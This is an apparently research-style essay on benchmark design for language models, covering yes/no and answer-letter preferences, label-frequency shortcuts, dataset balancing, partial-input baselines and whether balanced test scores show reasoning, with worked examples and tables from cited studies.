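No published study seems to combine balanced yes/no questions with unanswerable ones to test for reliance on label frequencies. BoolQ3L has unanswerable questions, but its answers are not balanced. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) makes unanswerable questions from existing multiple-choice labels. It pools the options from many questions into one list, deletes some of the correct options, and asks the model to match each question with an option. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) checks whether a model's probabilities are consistent by asking, for each label, whether it is true that the label applies and whether it is true that it does not. The table shows which parts of the method the main studies used.

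| Study | Yes/no questions | Balance | Unanswerable items |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Yin and Yang* | Already yes/no | For each question | No |
| POPE | From object annotations | Overall | No |
| Yuan and colleagues | One per label, in stages | No | "Vague" label |
| Roccabruna and colleagues | One per label | No | Removed |
| Kougia and colleagues | One per label | No | No |
| Rosenman and colleagues | One decision per pair and relation | Roughly, overall | No |
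| Verma and colleagues | No, four kinds of response | Some patterns weakened | "Irrelevant" response |
| Azizi and colleagues | Seven yes/no tasks | Exact for contract clauses, approximate for most others | No |

Giving a model the option to hand off a question does not replace testing it with unanswerable questions. Yang and colleagues let Jev reply that it could not reliably determine the answer and that a stronger model should take over. Jev gave this reply for 1.6% of the items from real tasks, including 3 of the 40 that it got wrong. But those items had answers, so the result shows only that Jev rarely flags its own errors.

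## How do a language model's own answer preferences distort the test?

A test can have equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers while the language model taking it still favours one of the two words. To answer a yes/no question, the model gives a score to every word that could come next, and its answer is whichever of "yes" and "no" scores higher. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, turns the two scores into a probability with the formula

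p(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[score(yes) − score(no)]))

The difference between the scores is the log odds of "yes". As a simplification, it has two parts:

score(yes) − score(no) = s + b

Here s depends on the question and the input, while b, the model's answer preference, is the same for every question.

Suppose a test has ten questions with the values of s below. With b = 0, the model answers "yes" whenever s is positive. With b = 1.1, which triples the odds of "yes", it answers "yes" whenever s is above −1.1.

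| Correct answer | s for each question | Right with b = 0 | Right with b = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 2.5, 1.5, 1.0, 0.5, −0.5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| "No" | −2.5, −1.5, −1.0, −0.5, 0.5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Total | | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 100% on the "yes" questions and falls from 80% to 40% on the "no" questions. Overall accuracy falls by only ten points, which hides the size of both changes. The model has lost no information, since moving the cut-off from 0 to 1.1 would restore the original answers. In signal detection terms, the response bias (c) has changed while the sensitivity (d′) is the same.

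Balancing the dataset doesn't change the model, so it can't remove the preference. It only stops the preference from raising accuracy. If 90% of the questions had the answer "yes", the same constant would raise accuracy from 80% to 94%. The constant also has the same form as the prior log odds in Bayes' rule, so a model that favours a word can look like a classifier that has learned which answer is common.

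### Answer letters in MMLU

The same problem affects multiple-choice letters. Moore, Roberts and colleagues studied it in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (2024) using MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects. The correct answers are spread fairly evenly over the letters, from an average of 23.1% for A to 27.0% for D.

To measure the models' preferences separately from their knowledge, the researchers left out the question, replaced the text of every option with the word "choice", and recorded the probability the model gave each letter as its answer. They avoided a completely empty prompt because a model might take "A" for the English article. They averaged the probabilities over all 24 orders of the letters and called this average the letter's base-rate probability, which is a property of the model, unlike a label's base rate in a dataset.

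All five models strongly preferred A. A is the least common correct answer in MMLU, so the models can't have learned this preference from the benchmark's answer key. GPT-2 was right nearly every time the answer was A and almost never otherwise. Mistral and SOLAR showed the same pattern less strongly. For these three models, accuracy on questions with a given correct letter correlated almost perfectly with that letter's base-rate probability. Moore and colleagues say this suggests a strong causal link, although each correlation uses only four data points, one per letter. For LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3, neither the correlation nor the difference in accuracy was significant.

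The researchers then tried counterfactual prompting, which puts each answer letter in the prompt in turn and measures the probability of the same next word. For example, they compared how likely "best" is after "answer choice A is the" and after "answer choice B is the". The popularity of "best" cannot favour any option because the word is the same for all of them. The correlation weakened for every model except LLaMA 3, and for Mistral it disappeared. But the letters still influenced the answers from within the prompt, and all five models still preferred some letters to others.

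Their other proposal, Nvr-X-MMLU, changes the benchmark instead. It consists of four versions of MMLU, and in each version one answer letter is never correct. A model's score is its lowest accuracy on the four. Random guessing scores 25%, as on MMLU, but always answering A scores 0%, because A is never correct in one of the versions. The table compares this score with the ordinary MMLU score.

| Model | MMLU, choosing a letter | Nvr-X-MMLU, choosing a letter | MMLU, counterfactual | Nvr-X-MMLU, counterfactual |
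|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 23.1% | 0.7% | 24.8% | 13.4% |
| LLaMA 2 | 34.8% | 31.4% | 26.0% | 20.1% |
| LLaMA 3 | 57.4% | 56.0% | 34.1% | 31.4% |
| Mistral | 39.3% | 27.3% | 33.8% | 10.7% |
| SOLAR | 56.4% | 50.3% | 36.6% | 11.3% |

When choosing a letter, every model did worst on the version in which A is never correct. Counterfactual prompting worsened results on this measure, with only LLaMA 3 staying above 25%.

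With two possible answers, the lowest accuracy still depends on how a model guesses, although Moore and colleagues present it as a measure of understanding that does not. Leaving out one answer means keeping only the "no" questions or only the "yes" questions, so their method amounts to reporting the "competence floor", which the preference lowers from 80% to 40% in the ten-question example. The results are also dated and cover only small models, none of which saw worked examples in the prompt.

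### "True or false" and "yes or no"

The choice of answer words can matter a great deal. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) gave five language models 300 school maths problems, each with a proposed answer, and asked whether that answer was right. For GPT-3.5, they also replaced "True or False" in the prompt with "Yes or No" and changed nothing else.

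| Prompt | "True or False" | "Yes or No" |
|---|---|---|
| Question ("Is the answer …?") | 75.67% | 49.00% |
| Question, with an instruction to solve the problem first | 80.33% | 80.00% |
| Statement ("The answer of the question is …") | 77.00% | 62.00% |
| Statement, with an instruction to solve the problem first | 82.33% | 87.67% |

The 49.00% suggests a strong lean towards "no" and is probably not the result of guessing. The "True or False" figures are identical to those that Song and colleagues report elsewhere for problems with correct proposed answers, so the comparison seems to cover only questions whose right answer is "yes". Always answering "yes" would score 100% on such questions. Confirming the lean would require the "Yes or No" results for wrong proposed answers, because the model may also have become worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

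The choice of answer words would have a large effect on a balanced test. With "True or False", GPT-3.5 rejected 96.67% of the wrong answers, for a balanced accuracy of about 86%. With "Yes or No", even if it rejected every wrong answer, its balanced accuracy would be only 74.5%.

Telling models to solve the problem first nearly closed the gap in the question format. Song and colleagues had noticed that models tended to choose an answer before working it out. Once a model has solved the problem, it has much stronger evidence, so s is large and a preference of about a point rarely changes the answer.

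Solving first doesn't always work. Gemma 7B had the opposite bias, accepting 98.33% of the right answers but rejecting only 10.00% of the wrong ones. Solving first cut the difference between these two accuracies from 88 to 13 percentage points in the question format, but only from 70 to 60 in the statement format. On a second dataset, of simple deductions, it increased the difference in the statement format from 83 to 99 points.

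### Do newer models have answer preferences?

*Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) shows that they still do, although it was designed to study how extra reasoning changes a model's interpretation of words like "some". People who hear "Some boys play" usually conclude that not all of them do, but the sentence is still literally true if all of them play. The researchers asked models whether the speaker believes that not all boys play, with "yes" for the everyday reading and "no" for the literal one.

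A model that simply began to say "yes" more often would seem to have changed its interpretation, so the researchers added three checks. First, they removed the speaker's sentence to see whether "yes" still became more common. Second, they reversed the question by asking whether it was still open whether not all boys play, which makes "no" the answer for the everyday reading. Third, they had the model choose whether the second statement must be true, may be true or false, or must be false. The table shows the change, in percentage points, from the least reasoning to the most.

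| Model | Everyday reading, original question | Everyday reading, reversed question | Everyday reading, three options | "Yes" without the speaker's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −15.2 | −3.4 (not significant) | −8.8 | +26.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +19.2 | −13.0 | −9.7 | +7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +10.8 | +5.0 | −1.3 (not significant) | +3.9 (not significant) |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows the distortion most clearly. With reasoning, it favoured the everyday reading more on the original question, but less on the reversed question and when given three options. Kou and colleagues attribute much of the rise on the original question to a shift towards "yes". Claude Opus 4.8 moved slightly towards the everyday reading in both wordings, which a preference for one word cannot explain.

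These figures show that a model's preference for "yes" can vary with the amount of reasoning, so a correction measured at one setting may be wrong at another. They measure only changes, so they don't show how strongly any of the models favours "yes" at a given setting. Answer words also affect Jev, which scored close to chance when its options were named "yes" and "no".

### What the remedies assume

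We can try all four remedies below on one question from the first table. Its correct answer is "no" and s = −0.5, but a preference of 1.1 for "yes" raises the log odds to 0.6, so the model wrongly answers "yes".

**Swapping the order of the answers** removes a preference for a letter or a position. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) use this method in *BayesBench* to measure how language models update their beliefs. They ask a question with K options K times, rotating the options so that each appears once in every position, then combine the probabilities. With two options, the first prompt lists "A. Yes, B. No" and the second lists "A. No, B. Yes". If the log odds of "yes" would be 0.6 without a letter preference, and a preference for A shifts them by 0.8, they are 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 for the first prompt and 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 for the second. The average is 0.6, the value without the preference.

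Rotating the options still leaves the answer wrong, because the preference for the word "yes" follows the word to each position. Kou and colleagues shuffled the options in every trial and still found shifts towards "yes". Rotation also cancels a preference for a position only if that preference is the same whichever option is there. With more than two options, rotation keeps most of them next to the same neighbours, so it does not cancel an effect of which option comes just before another. Using every possible order would cancel that effect, but four options have 24 orders.

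**Neutral answer symbols** replace the words "yes" and "no". The prompt might assign X to "yes" and Y to "no", then swap them in a second version. Suppose the log odds of "yes" would be −0.5 without a symbol preference, and the model favours X by 0.8. The log odds are then −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3 in the first version and −0.5 − 0.8 = −1.3 in the second. Their average is −0.5, so the answer is "no". Counting the two answers instead of averaging the log odds would give a tie, since the first is "yes" and the second is "no".

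Lu used this control in a study of whether signals inside a model track the correctness of an answer or the model's own judgement of it. In the main experiments, the models judged answers with "Yes" or "No", and the signal associated with the model's judgement carried over to new tasks better than the one associated with correctness. With X and Y, the difference went the same way in all 16 comparisons, though four were inconclusive. The individual judgements were less stable. OLMo-3-7B confidently rejected 70 correct MMLU answers with "Yes" and "No", but only 4 with the neutral symbols. The model may have leaned towards "No", or the averaging may have left fewer confident judgements.

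Using neutral symbols as answers requires the model to keep track of each symbol's arbitrarily assigned meaning. A weak model may confuse the two meanings, which lowers its score for reasons unrelated to the question.

**Reversing the question** keeps "yes" and "no" as the answers but changes which one is correct. "Did the strike end before the election began?" becomes "Had the election begun by the time the strike ended?" This reverses the sign of the evidence but leaves the preference for "yes" unchanged. In the example, the log odds of "yes" are −0.5 + 1.1 = 0.6 for the original question and 0.5 + 1.1 = 1.6 for the reversed one. The evidence is half the difference, (0.6 − 1.6)/2 = −0.5, and the preference is half the sum, (0.6 + 1.6)/2 = 1.1. Of the four methods, only reversal measures the preference for "yes" on the test questions themselves.

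The calculation works only if the model processes the reversal correctly. Models that ignore a phrase like "Is it false that", as LAYA and VON largely did, give the same answer to both versions, so their response to the evidence is counted as a preference. A reversed question without a negation is safer, but it may still be harder than the original. The two versions must also be exact opposites. In the strike example, "Did the strike end after the election began?" is not an exact opposite, because the answer to both questions is "no" if the two events coincided.

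**Reweighting the answer probabilities** needs no second version of each question. It has three steps:

1. Measure how likely the model is to answer "yes" when the input is missing or has no content.
2. Divide the probability of each answer to a real question by the probability of the same answer in step 1.
3. Rescale the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose the model answers "yes" with a probability of 75% without an input and 65% for the real question. Dividing each answer's probability for the real question by its probability without an input gives 0.65/0.75 = 0.87 for "yes" and 0.35/0.25 = 1.40 for "no". After these values are rescaled to sum to 1, the probability of "yes" is 38%, so the answer changes to "no". The correction gives the model a uniform prior, so both answers would be equally likely without any evidence.

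The first step is the weak point, because a question without an input is unusual and the model's answer to it may not reflect its preference on real questions. Moore and colleagues measured such probabilities but did not use them to correct answers. In their results, LLaMA 3 strongly preferred A when there was no question, yet its accuracy hardly depended on which letter was correct. Dividing by the measured preference could have needlessly biased its answers against A. Similarly, with more reasoning, GPT-5 answered "yes" far more often when the speaker's sentence was missing, but less often when it was present.

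Another way to estimate the preference is to choose the constant that makes the average probability of "yes" 50% across a balanced set of real questions. All the questions should share one constant, because a separate constant for each label asked about would also remove any tendency to say "yes" more often for common labels, which the test is meant to detect.

Methods that use probabilities need access to them, but some services return only the few most likely next words, so one of the two answers may be missing. Lu derived the missing probability from that of the other answer, and found that the full calculation would not have changed any of the judgements. When a model reasons at length before answering, the probability of the final word mostly reflects the conclusion it has just written, so correcting that probability may change little.

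### Telling a preference from a learned label frequency

An answer preference belongs to a word, and a label-frequency shortcut belongs to a label. Let f be the amount that a label's frequency adds to the log odds that the label applies, positive for common labels and negative for rare ones. For a model that understands the reversal, the log odds of "yes" are

s + f + b for the original question

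−s − f + b for the reversed question

Half the sum is again the answer preference, b, and half the difference is now s + f, the evidence plus the effect of label frequency. Reversal therefore separates b from f, but not f from s. Balancing "yes" and "no" questions within each label helps separate f from s. If the two kinds of question about each label are about equally difficult, their values of s roughly cancel on average, and the remaining differences between labels come mainly from f.

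The table shows how often three invented systems would answer "yes" on a test balanced within each label. The label "before" is common in the training data, and "after" is rare. A system without either tendency would answer "yes" to about half the questions in every column.

| System | "Before", original | "Before", reversed | "After", original | "After", reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the word "yes" | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
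| Prefers the label "before" | 65% | 35% | 35% | 65% |
| Prefers the label "before" and ignores the reversal | 65% | 65% | 35% | 35% |

The three systems would look the same if the test included only the original "before" questions. The "after" questions reveal the word preference, and the reversed questions show whether the system handles the change in wording correctly.

A preference for "yes" or "no" can also come from training labels. A model trained on far more "no" questions than "yes" questions, as DeBERTa was, may learn to answer "no" whatever label the question names. In the table, its results would look like the first system's, but with percentages below 50%. To find the source, one can measure the preference before and after training, or train a second copy on equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions. A preference that was there before training, or that remains in the second copy,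 did not come from the answer counts.

For a prompted model with no training on the task, the patterns in the table show what its preference is tied to, but not what caused it. A model may favour "before" because that label is common in a dataset in its pretraining data, or because the word is common in English.

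## Which shortcuts survive the balancing?

When each label has equal numbers of yes and no answers, a classifier can't do better than chance by looking only at which label a question asks about. It may still be able to guess the answer from other words in the question or from words in the passage.

Suppose a test-maker has 200 news reports, each with a marked pair of events. Half are labeled "before" because the event mentioned first happened first, and half are labeled "after" because it happened second. Each report gets two questions, one about its true label, where the correct answer is "yes", and one about the other label, where the correct answer is "no". The word "police" occurs in 80 of the 100 "before" reports but only 20 of the 100 "after" reports, because crime reporters tend to tell events in order.

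| Asked label | Report contains "police" | Answer is "yes" | Answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Yes | 80 | 20 |
| Before | No | 20 | 80 |
| After | Yes | 20 | 80 |
| After | No | 80 | 20 |

Each label has 100 "yes" and 100 "no" answers, so a rule that uses only the asked label scores 50%. Another rule answers "yes" to "before" and "no" to "after" if the report contains "police", and does the reverse if it doesn't. This rule gets 320 of the 400 questions right, or 80%, without using the report's description of the two events. The word "police" helps predict the answer only in combination with the asked label, because half of the questions about reports containing it have the answer "yes".

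### Competency problems

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, set a strict standard for a dataset without cues. They describe each input by its features, such as whether it contains a particular word. A task is a competency problem if no single feature carries any information about the answer. For yes/no answers, this means

p(yes | feature i) = 0.5 for every feature i

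Most film reviews that contain the word "amazing" are positive, so a program that only has to sort reviews should use that correlation. But a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone, because it can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence. Gardner and colleagues therefore count every correlation between a single word and the answer as spurious in a test of understanding, even if it holds in the real world.

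They also provide a statistical test. If a word occurs n times and a share p̂ of those occurrences have a given answer, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p₀ is the share one would expect without any correlation, such as 1/2 for two equally common answers. The larger z is, the less plausible it is that the correlation arose by chance. Testing thousands of words will turn up some large values by chance, so the threshold has to be higher. For the 28,000 words in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as MNLI, the researchers used a significance level of 0.01/28,000, which corresponds to a z of about 5.

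A very large number of words exceeded that threshold. Some, such as "nobody" and "sleeping", were already notorious for indicating a contradiction. Others were ordinary words such as "for" and "to", which go with the neutral label. The researchers then gave single words to ALBERT, a language model trained on SNLI. For each label, the model's average probability was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words most strongly associated with that label than for the 50 least associated. The researchers acknowledge that single words are unnatural inputs, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

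Almost any dataset that people collect will fail this test if it is large enough. In the researchers' model of data collection, a person draws examples from an unbiased source. Whenever "amazing" appears in a negative example, the person discards the example with probability r and draws again. The remaining examples with "amazing" are positive and negative in the ratio 1 to 1 − r, so the positive share is 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.1, that share is 52.6%. With 100 occurrences, z is 0.5, but with 10,000 it is 5.3, which is above the strict threshold for SNLI. More data collected the same way makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't reduce it. Adding annotators helps only to the extent that their habits differ, and they usually share the same instructions and language.

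A large dataset can therefore fail the test even if its shortcuts are weak. Answering "positive" whenever "amazing" occurs would gain just 2.6 points over guessing on those examples. A random 24% of SNLI had far fewer significant words than the full dataset, although the same people had written it in the same way. In a small test set, strong shortcuts can go undetected. A word that occurs 100 times and predicts the answer 70% of the time has a z of 4 and would pass at the strict threshold.

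Gardner and colleagues also worked out when editing examples removes such cues. Suppose 70% of the questions with a certain word have the answer "yes", and people edit them without removing the word. If every edit reverses the answer, only 30% of the edited questions have the answer "yes", so the word now predicts "no". If half of the edits reverse it, the share becomes 50%, which removes the cue. Close to half of the edits to BoolQ questions reversed the answer, and almost no word in the edited questions predicted the answer significantly. In a set of film reviews, nearly every edit reversed the label, and predictive words were about as common as before.

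### How far can balancing go?

In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) extend this standard beyond single words and conclude that creating more balanced datasets is not the way to deal with spurious correlations.

Their first premise is that balancing single words can leave combinations of words unbalanced. They give a training set of four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can get all four phrases right by learning what the words mean or by memorising the pairs. Given the new phrase "not very good", a model that memorised the pairs recognises "very good" and answers "positive". Preventing this would require balancing pairs of words too, and the same reasoning applies to longer combinations.

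The second premise is that balancing every combination leaves nothing to learn. The logical function XOR is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Neither input predicts the value alone, but together they determine it. Balancing the pairs would add a copy of each pair with the opposite value, so no pair would have a correct answer. Balancing all combinations up to the length of the longest text does the same to a text dataset. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether any intermediate amount of balancing would remove all the shortcuts and keep the useful information.

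When there are two labels, balanced yes/no questions have the XOR structure by design. The asked label and the true label together determine the answer, but neither does alone. A test-maker can't balance the asked label against everything in the report, because then no question would have a correct answer. Someone has to decide that "police" is a cue and "the strike ended on Monday" is evidence, and word counts alone can't settle that. Schwartz and Stanovsky cite concurrent work by Jacob Eisenstein, who concluded that identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the subject.

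Their third premise is that some correlations are useful knowledge. Elephants are usually taller than zebras, and people are usually happy to receive a gift. Such assumptions are sometimes wrong, but texts leave so much unstated that readers need them. A model trained on data without these regularities could not learn them. (They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they agree are worth removing.)

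The third premise is about training data, so it is a much weaker objection to balancing a test. Balancing a test stops general assumptions from raising the score without removing anything the model has learned. Schwartz and Stanovsky also accept that balancing removes some shortcuts and can help models generalise. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that a balanced test is free of shortcuts, but it does little to justify leaving a test unbalanced.

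One of their alternatives to balancing is to let models abstain or ask for more information. Requiring a model to always choose a label encourages it to guess from weak correlations when the input doesn't contain enough evidence. They gave a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought". The model classified it as positive with 99.99% confidence, although the writer might have been disappointed. This is a single example, as they point out, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

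Abstaining is in some tension with the third premise, because general assumptions are most useful when a text leaves the answer open, which is also when a model should abstain. Schwartz and Stanovsky recognise this and consider when to make an educated guess an open research question. A test with unanswerable questions avoids the problem by asking only what the report determines, though the unanswerable questions can have cues of their own.

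### What partial-input baselines reveal

A partial-input baseline is a model that receives only part of the input, such as the question without the passage. If it scores above chance, that part contains information about the answer.

*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* tests a very simple shortcut that ignores the exam question and picks the option that was most often a correct answer in the training data. It got 28.09% of 3,842 test questions right, compared with 25.04% expected by chance. The shortcut works because answers recur, with only 65,649 different correct answers across the 134,416 training questions. Spreading the correct answers evenly over the letters A to D would not remove the advantage.

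The baseline shows that the dataset contains a cue, but not that a particular model uses it. When the same study mismatched questions and options as a control, the trained models' accuracy fell to an average of 24.2%. If the models had mainly favoured frequently correct answers, their accuracy should have stayed above chance.

Models in another study did stay above chance. *Understanding Prior Bias and Choice Paralysis in Transformer-based Language Representation Models* (Shen and Kejriwal, 2022) tested RoBERTa models trained on four benchmarks of everyday reasoning, with the correct options spread evenly across the answer positions. The researchers replaced each prompt with one from another item and counted how often the model still chose the option that was correct for the original prompt.

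| Benchmark | What the model has to choose | Chance | Accuracy with the wrong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | A way to achieve a practical goal | 50% | 72% |
| aNLI | An explanation for two observations | 50% | 59% |
| SocialIQA | An answer about people's behaviour | 33% | 40% |
| HellaSwag | What happens next | 25% | 61% |

HellaSwag is the most striking case because its makers generated the wrong options to fool models. This fits the view that filtering leaves subtler cues. Shen and Kejriwal found that neither the length of the options nor their word overlap with the prompt was a likely explanation, and left the cause open. Some wrong options may be implausible in any context. If so, the models would be using general knowledge, but their normal scores would still overstate how much they relied on the prompt.

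In another probe, they replaced the correct option with one from a different item, so that every option was wrong. They argue that an ideal model would then choose at random. On PIQA, RoBERTa chose the replacement only 37% of the time and otherwise chose the original wrong option, which was usually closer to the topic. This may not be a fault, since an incorrect answer on the right topic may be better than an irrelevant one.

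A high partial-input score does not always mean the dataset is flawed. *I'd rather just go to bed* (Louis, Roth and Radlinski, 2020) presents 34,268 pairs of a yes/no question and an indirect reply. The title is an example of such a reply, to a dinner invitation. The task is to decide whether the reply means "yes", "no", "yes, on some condition" or something in between.

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
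| None (always "yes") | 49.3% |
| Question only | 56.0% |
| Reply only | 81.7% |
| Question and reply | 87.8% |

Louis and colleagues treat the score of 81.7% without the question as a finding about indirect answers, because the task is to interpret the reply, and "I would like that" means "yes" after almost any invitation. In most reading tests, such a score would be alarming. The question still matters in some cases. For example, "I have plenty of energy" means "no" after "Do you need a nap?"

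The question-only score is more suspicious. Each question had up to ten replies, and for some questions they all meant the same thing. For example, all ten replies to "Ready for the weekend?" meant "yes". The researchers divided the question-reply pairs at random, so replies to the same question could end up in both the training and the test data, and a model could memorise the usual answer. When they tested the question-only model on conversational situations not in its training data, its lead over always answering "yes" shrank from 6.7 points to 2.9. Balancing "yes" and "no" answers overall would not have prevented this memorisation.

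### The word "not" in arguments

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found cues in the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a dataset with evenly distributed labels, and then removed most of those cues. Each item has a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants, which are statements that could connect the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run reached 77%, three points below the average for untrained people.

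Niven and Kao tested whether a word is a useful cue by looking at the items where it occurs in only one of the two warrants. The word's coverage is the share of all items that meet this condition, and its productivity is the share of those items in which the warrant with the word is correct. For "not", the coverage was 64% and the productivity 61%. A classifier that chose the warrant with "not" when only one contained it, and guessed otherwise, would therefore be right 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 57% of the time. On the test items alone, where the productivity was only 52%, it would be right 51.5% of the time. BERT must have used other cues too, because its best run reached 71% when given only the warrants.

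In the best runs, accuracy rose from 71% with only the warrants to 75% when the reason was added, and to 73% when the claim was added instead. Niven and Kao add these gains of four and two points to the 71% and conclude that cues account for all of the 77% accuracy reached with the full input. This calculation is unconvincing because gains measured separately need not add up when the inputs are combined. Median accuracy also fell from 67.5% with only the warrants to 57.4% when the reason was added and 50.3% when the claim was added instead.

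The balanced test is better evidence. It adds a copy of each item with the claim negated, which makes the other warrant correct. For example, when "Google is not a harmful monopoly" becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the correct warrant becomes "all other search engines redirect to Google". Each warrant is now correct once and wrong once with the same reason, so no rule that ignores the claim can score above 50%. BERT models trained on the original items scored 53% at best, which suggests that they had learned almost nothing except cues in the warrants. BERT is an old model and had only 1,210 training items, so we can't infer from this result how current models would do.

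BERT still scored above chance after training on balanced items. Niven and Kao attribute this to remaining patterns that combine the claim and the warrant. Balancing single words cannot remove such patterns.

### Common verbs and valid inferences

Word frequency can also be a cue, even when all labels are equally frequent. In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) studied pairs of sentences where a model has to decide whether the first implies the second. In four datasets, the second sentence tended to have the more common verb when the first implied it, and the less common verb when it did not.

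The pattern reflects a real tendency in English. If Ann whispers to Bob, she talks to him, and "talk" is both more general and more common than "whisper". In the lexical database WordNet, the general verb in such pairs was on average about three times as frequent as the specific one. But a model that has learned this pattern will make mistakes when the more common verb is in the first sentence of a valid inference.

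The researchers divided one test set into pairs that fit the pattern and pairs that go against it. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a random valid inference higher than a random invalid one. Guessing gives 50%. "Trained" models had additional training on another set of inferences.

| Model | Fits the pattern, untrained | Against the pattern, untrained | Fits the pattern, trained | Against the pattern, trained |
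|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.0% | 61.7% | 85.2% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-8B | 73.5% | 65.0% | 80.8% | 62.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3% | 57.2% | 83.6% | 58.8% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 84.3% | 70.6% | 85.3% | 69.7% |

For the three smaller models, training raised scores a lot on the pairs that fit the pattern and changed them little on the others. On a test made up mostly of fitting pairs, this would look like better reasoning. A rule that only compared the verbs' frequencies would score 0% on the pairs that go against the pattern, but every model scored above 50% on them, so the models must have used other information too. Those pairs may also be harder for reasons unrelated to frequency.

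### When a partial-input baseline finds nothing

In the "police" example, a model given only the question scores 50%, and so does a model given only the report. But a rule that combines one word from the report with the label in the question scores 80%, so scores of 50% on both baselines don't rule out a shortcut.

In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) constructed artificial datasets with trivial patterns in the full input that no partial-input model can detect. They also found such patterns in SNLI. When they added simple patterns from the first sentence of each pair to a model given only the second, it solved 15% of the examples that earlier work had considered "hard".

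A baseline can also miss a cue because its model is too weak. When Niven and Kao gave only the warrants to a simple model based on word vectors, its median accuracy was 57.2%, ten points below BERT's. Testing only the simple model would have greatly underestimated how predictive the cues were.

Test-makers can look for some combinations by applying the z-test separately to each asked label. For example, "police" has a z of 0 across all questions, but 80% of the 100 "before" questions about reports with "police" have the answer "yes", which gives a z of 6. With three asked labels, this takes only three times as many tests. Checking every pair of words in a vocabulary of 28,000 would take about 392 million tests, and most pairs would be too rare to give a clear result.

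## Can the test tell reasoning from pattern matching?

Suppose a test-maker balances the answers within each label, removes every cue they find, such as "police", and a classifier still gets 90% of the questions right. Whether this score shows that the classifier reasons about the order of events depends on what counts as reasoning and on which other kinds of system could also reach 90%.

### Working definitions

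Here, a system reasons if it gets its answer from relations that the input states or implies, using steps that would also work with different content. If A ended before B began, and B ended before C began, then A ended before C began, whether the letters stand for strikes, floods or invented festivals. A system matches patterns if it gets its answer from the input's resemblance to cases it has seen, including resemblance in irrelevant details. If it has seen many stories about earthquakes and their aftershocks, it may put the earthquake first even when the report describes an aftershock of an earlier earthquake. A label-frequency shortcut is cruder than either, because in its simplest form it ignores the input.

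Researchers disagree about whether a system that matches patterns can also be reasoning. Many critics of language models think it can't. They point to models that solve one version of a problem but fail another with the same structure, and conclude that the models rely on shallow associations. Others distinguish competence from performance. They argue that a system may have an abstract ability that shows only sometimes, so success on one version can still be evidence of that ability even if the system fails another.

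*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) rejects the distinction between reasoning and pattern matching, arguing that people and neural networks both reason by matching patterns at various levels of abstraction. The researchers gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios with two possible completions, one more likely than the other. People chose the more likely one 71% of the time. The model that best fitted their answers, gemma-4-12b, chose it 61% of the time and did poorly on the same categories of question (the correlation was 0.89). The researchers then found neurons inside language models that respond to a scenario's particular content and others that respond to its abstract structure. Disturbing each kind showed that the content-sensitive neurons accounted for most of the resemblance to people.

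That result explains why models answer like people, which is not quite the same as explaining why they answer correctly. The resemblance includes shared errors, and the most accurate models, such as DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%), resembled people less. The evidence for the claim about people is also indirect, since nobody can disturb their neurons in the same way. Still, if Studdiford and Lupyan are even partly right, measuring how much a system's answers change with irrelevant details is more useful than deciding whether it "reasons" or "only matches patterns".

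### From "it passes" to "it reasons"

The argument from a good score to reasoning has five steps:

1. The classifier scores well above 50% on yes/no questions with within-label balance.
2. A rule that uses only the asked label scores 50% on them.
3. So the classifier uses something besides the asked label.
4. What it uses is the passage's evidence about the order of the two events.
5. A classifier that uses this evidence is reasoning about it.

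Step 1 is an observation, step 2 is arithmetic, and step 3 follows from them. But step 3 is a weaker claim than it looks, because the "something" could be a memory of the test items. Even a classifier that uses the passage may also rely on label frequencies, like the invented system that scored 68% with a strong preference for common labels.

Step 4 does not follow, because the rule that combined "police" with the label asked about scored 80% without using the report's account of the two events.

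Step 5 can fail even where step 4 holds. A system might look for the first "before" or "after" between the two events and read the order from it. It would correctly handle "The strike ended before the election began", but it would misread "The strike ended after long talks, before the election began" because it finds "after" first. If such sentences make up 10% of the test, the system scores 90%. It doesn't favor common labels, and the word it relies on is usually real evidence, but it is still matching a pattern that happens to fit most sentences.

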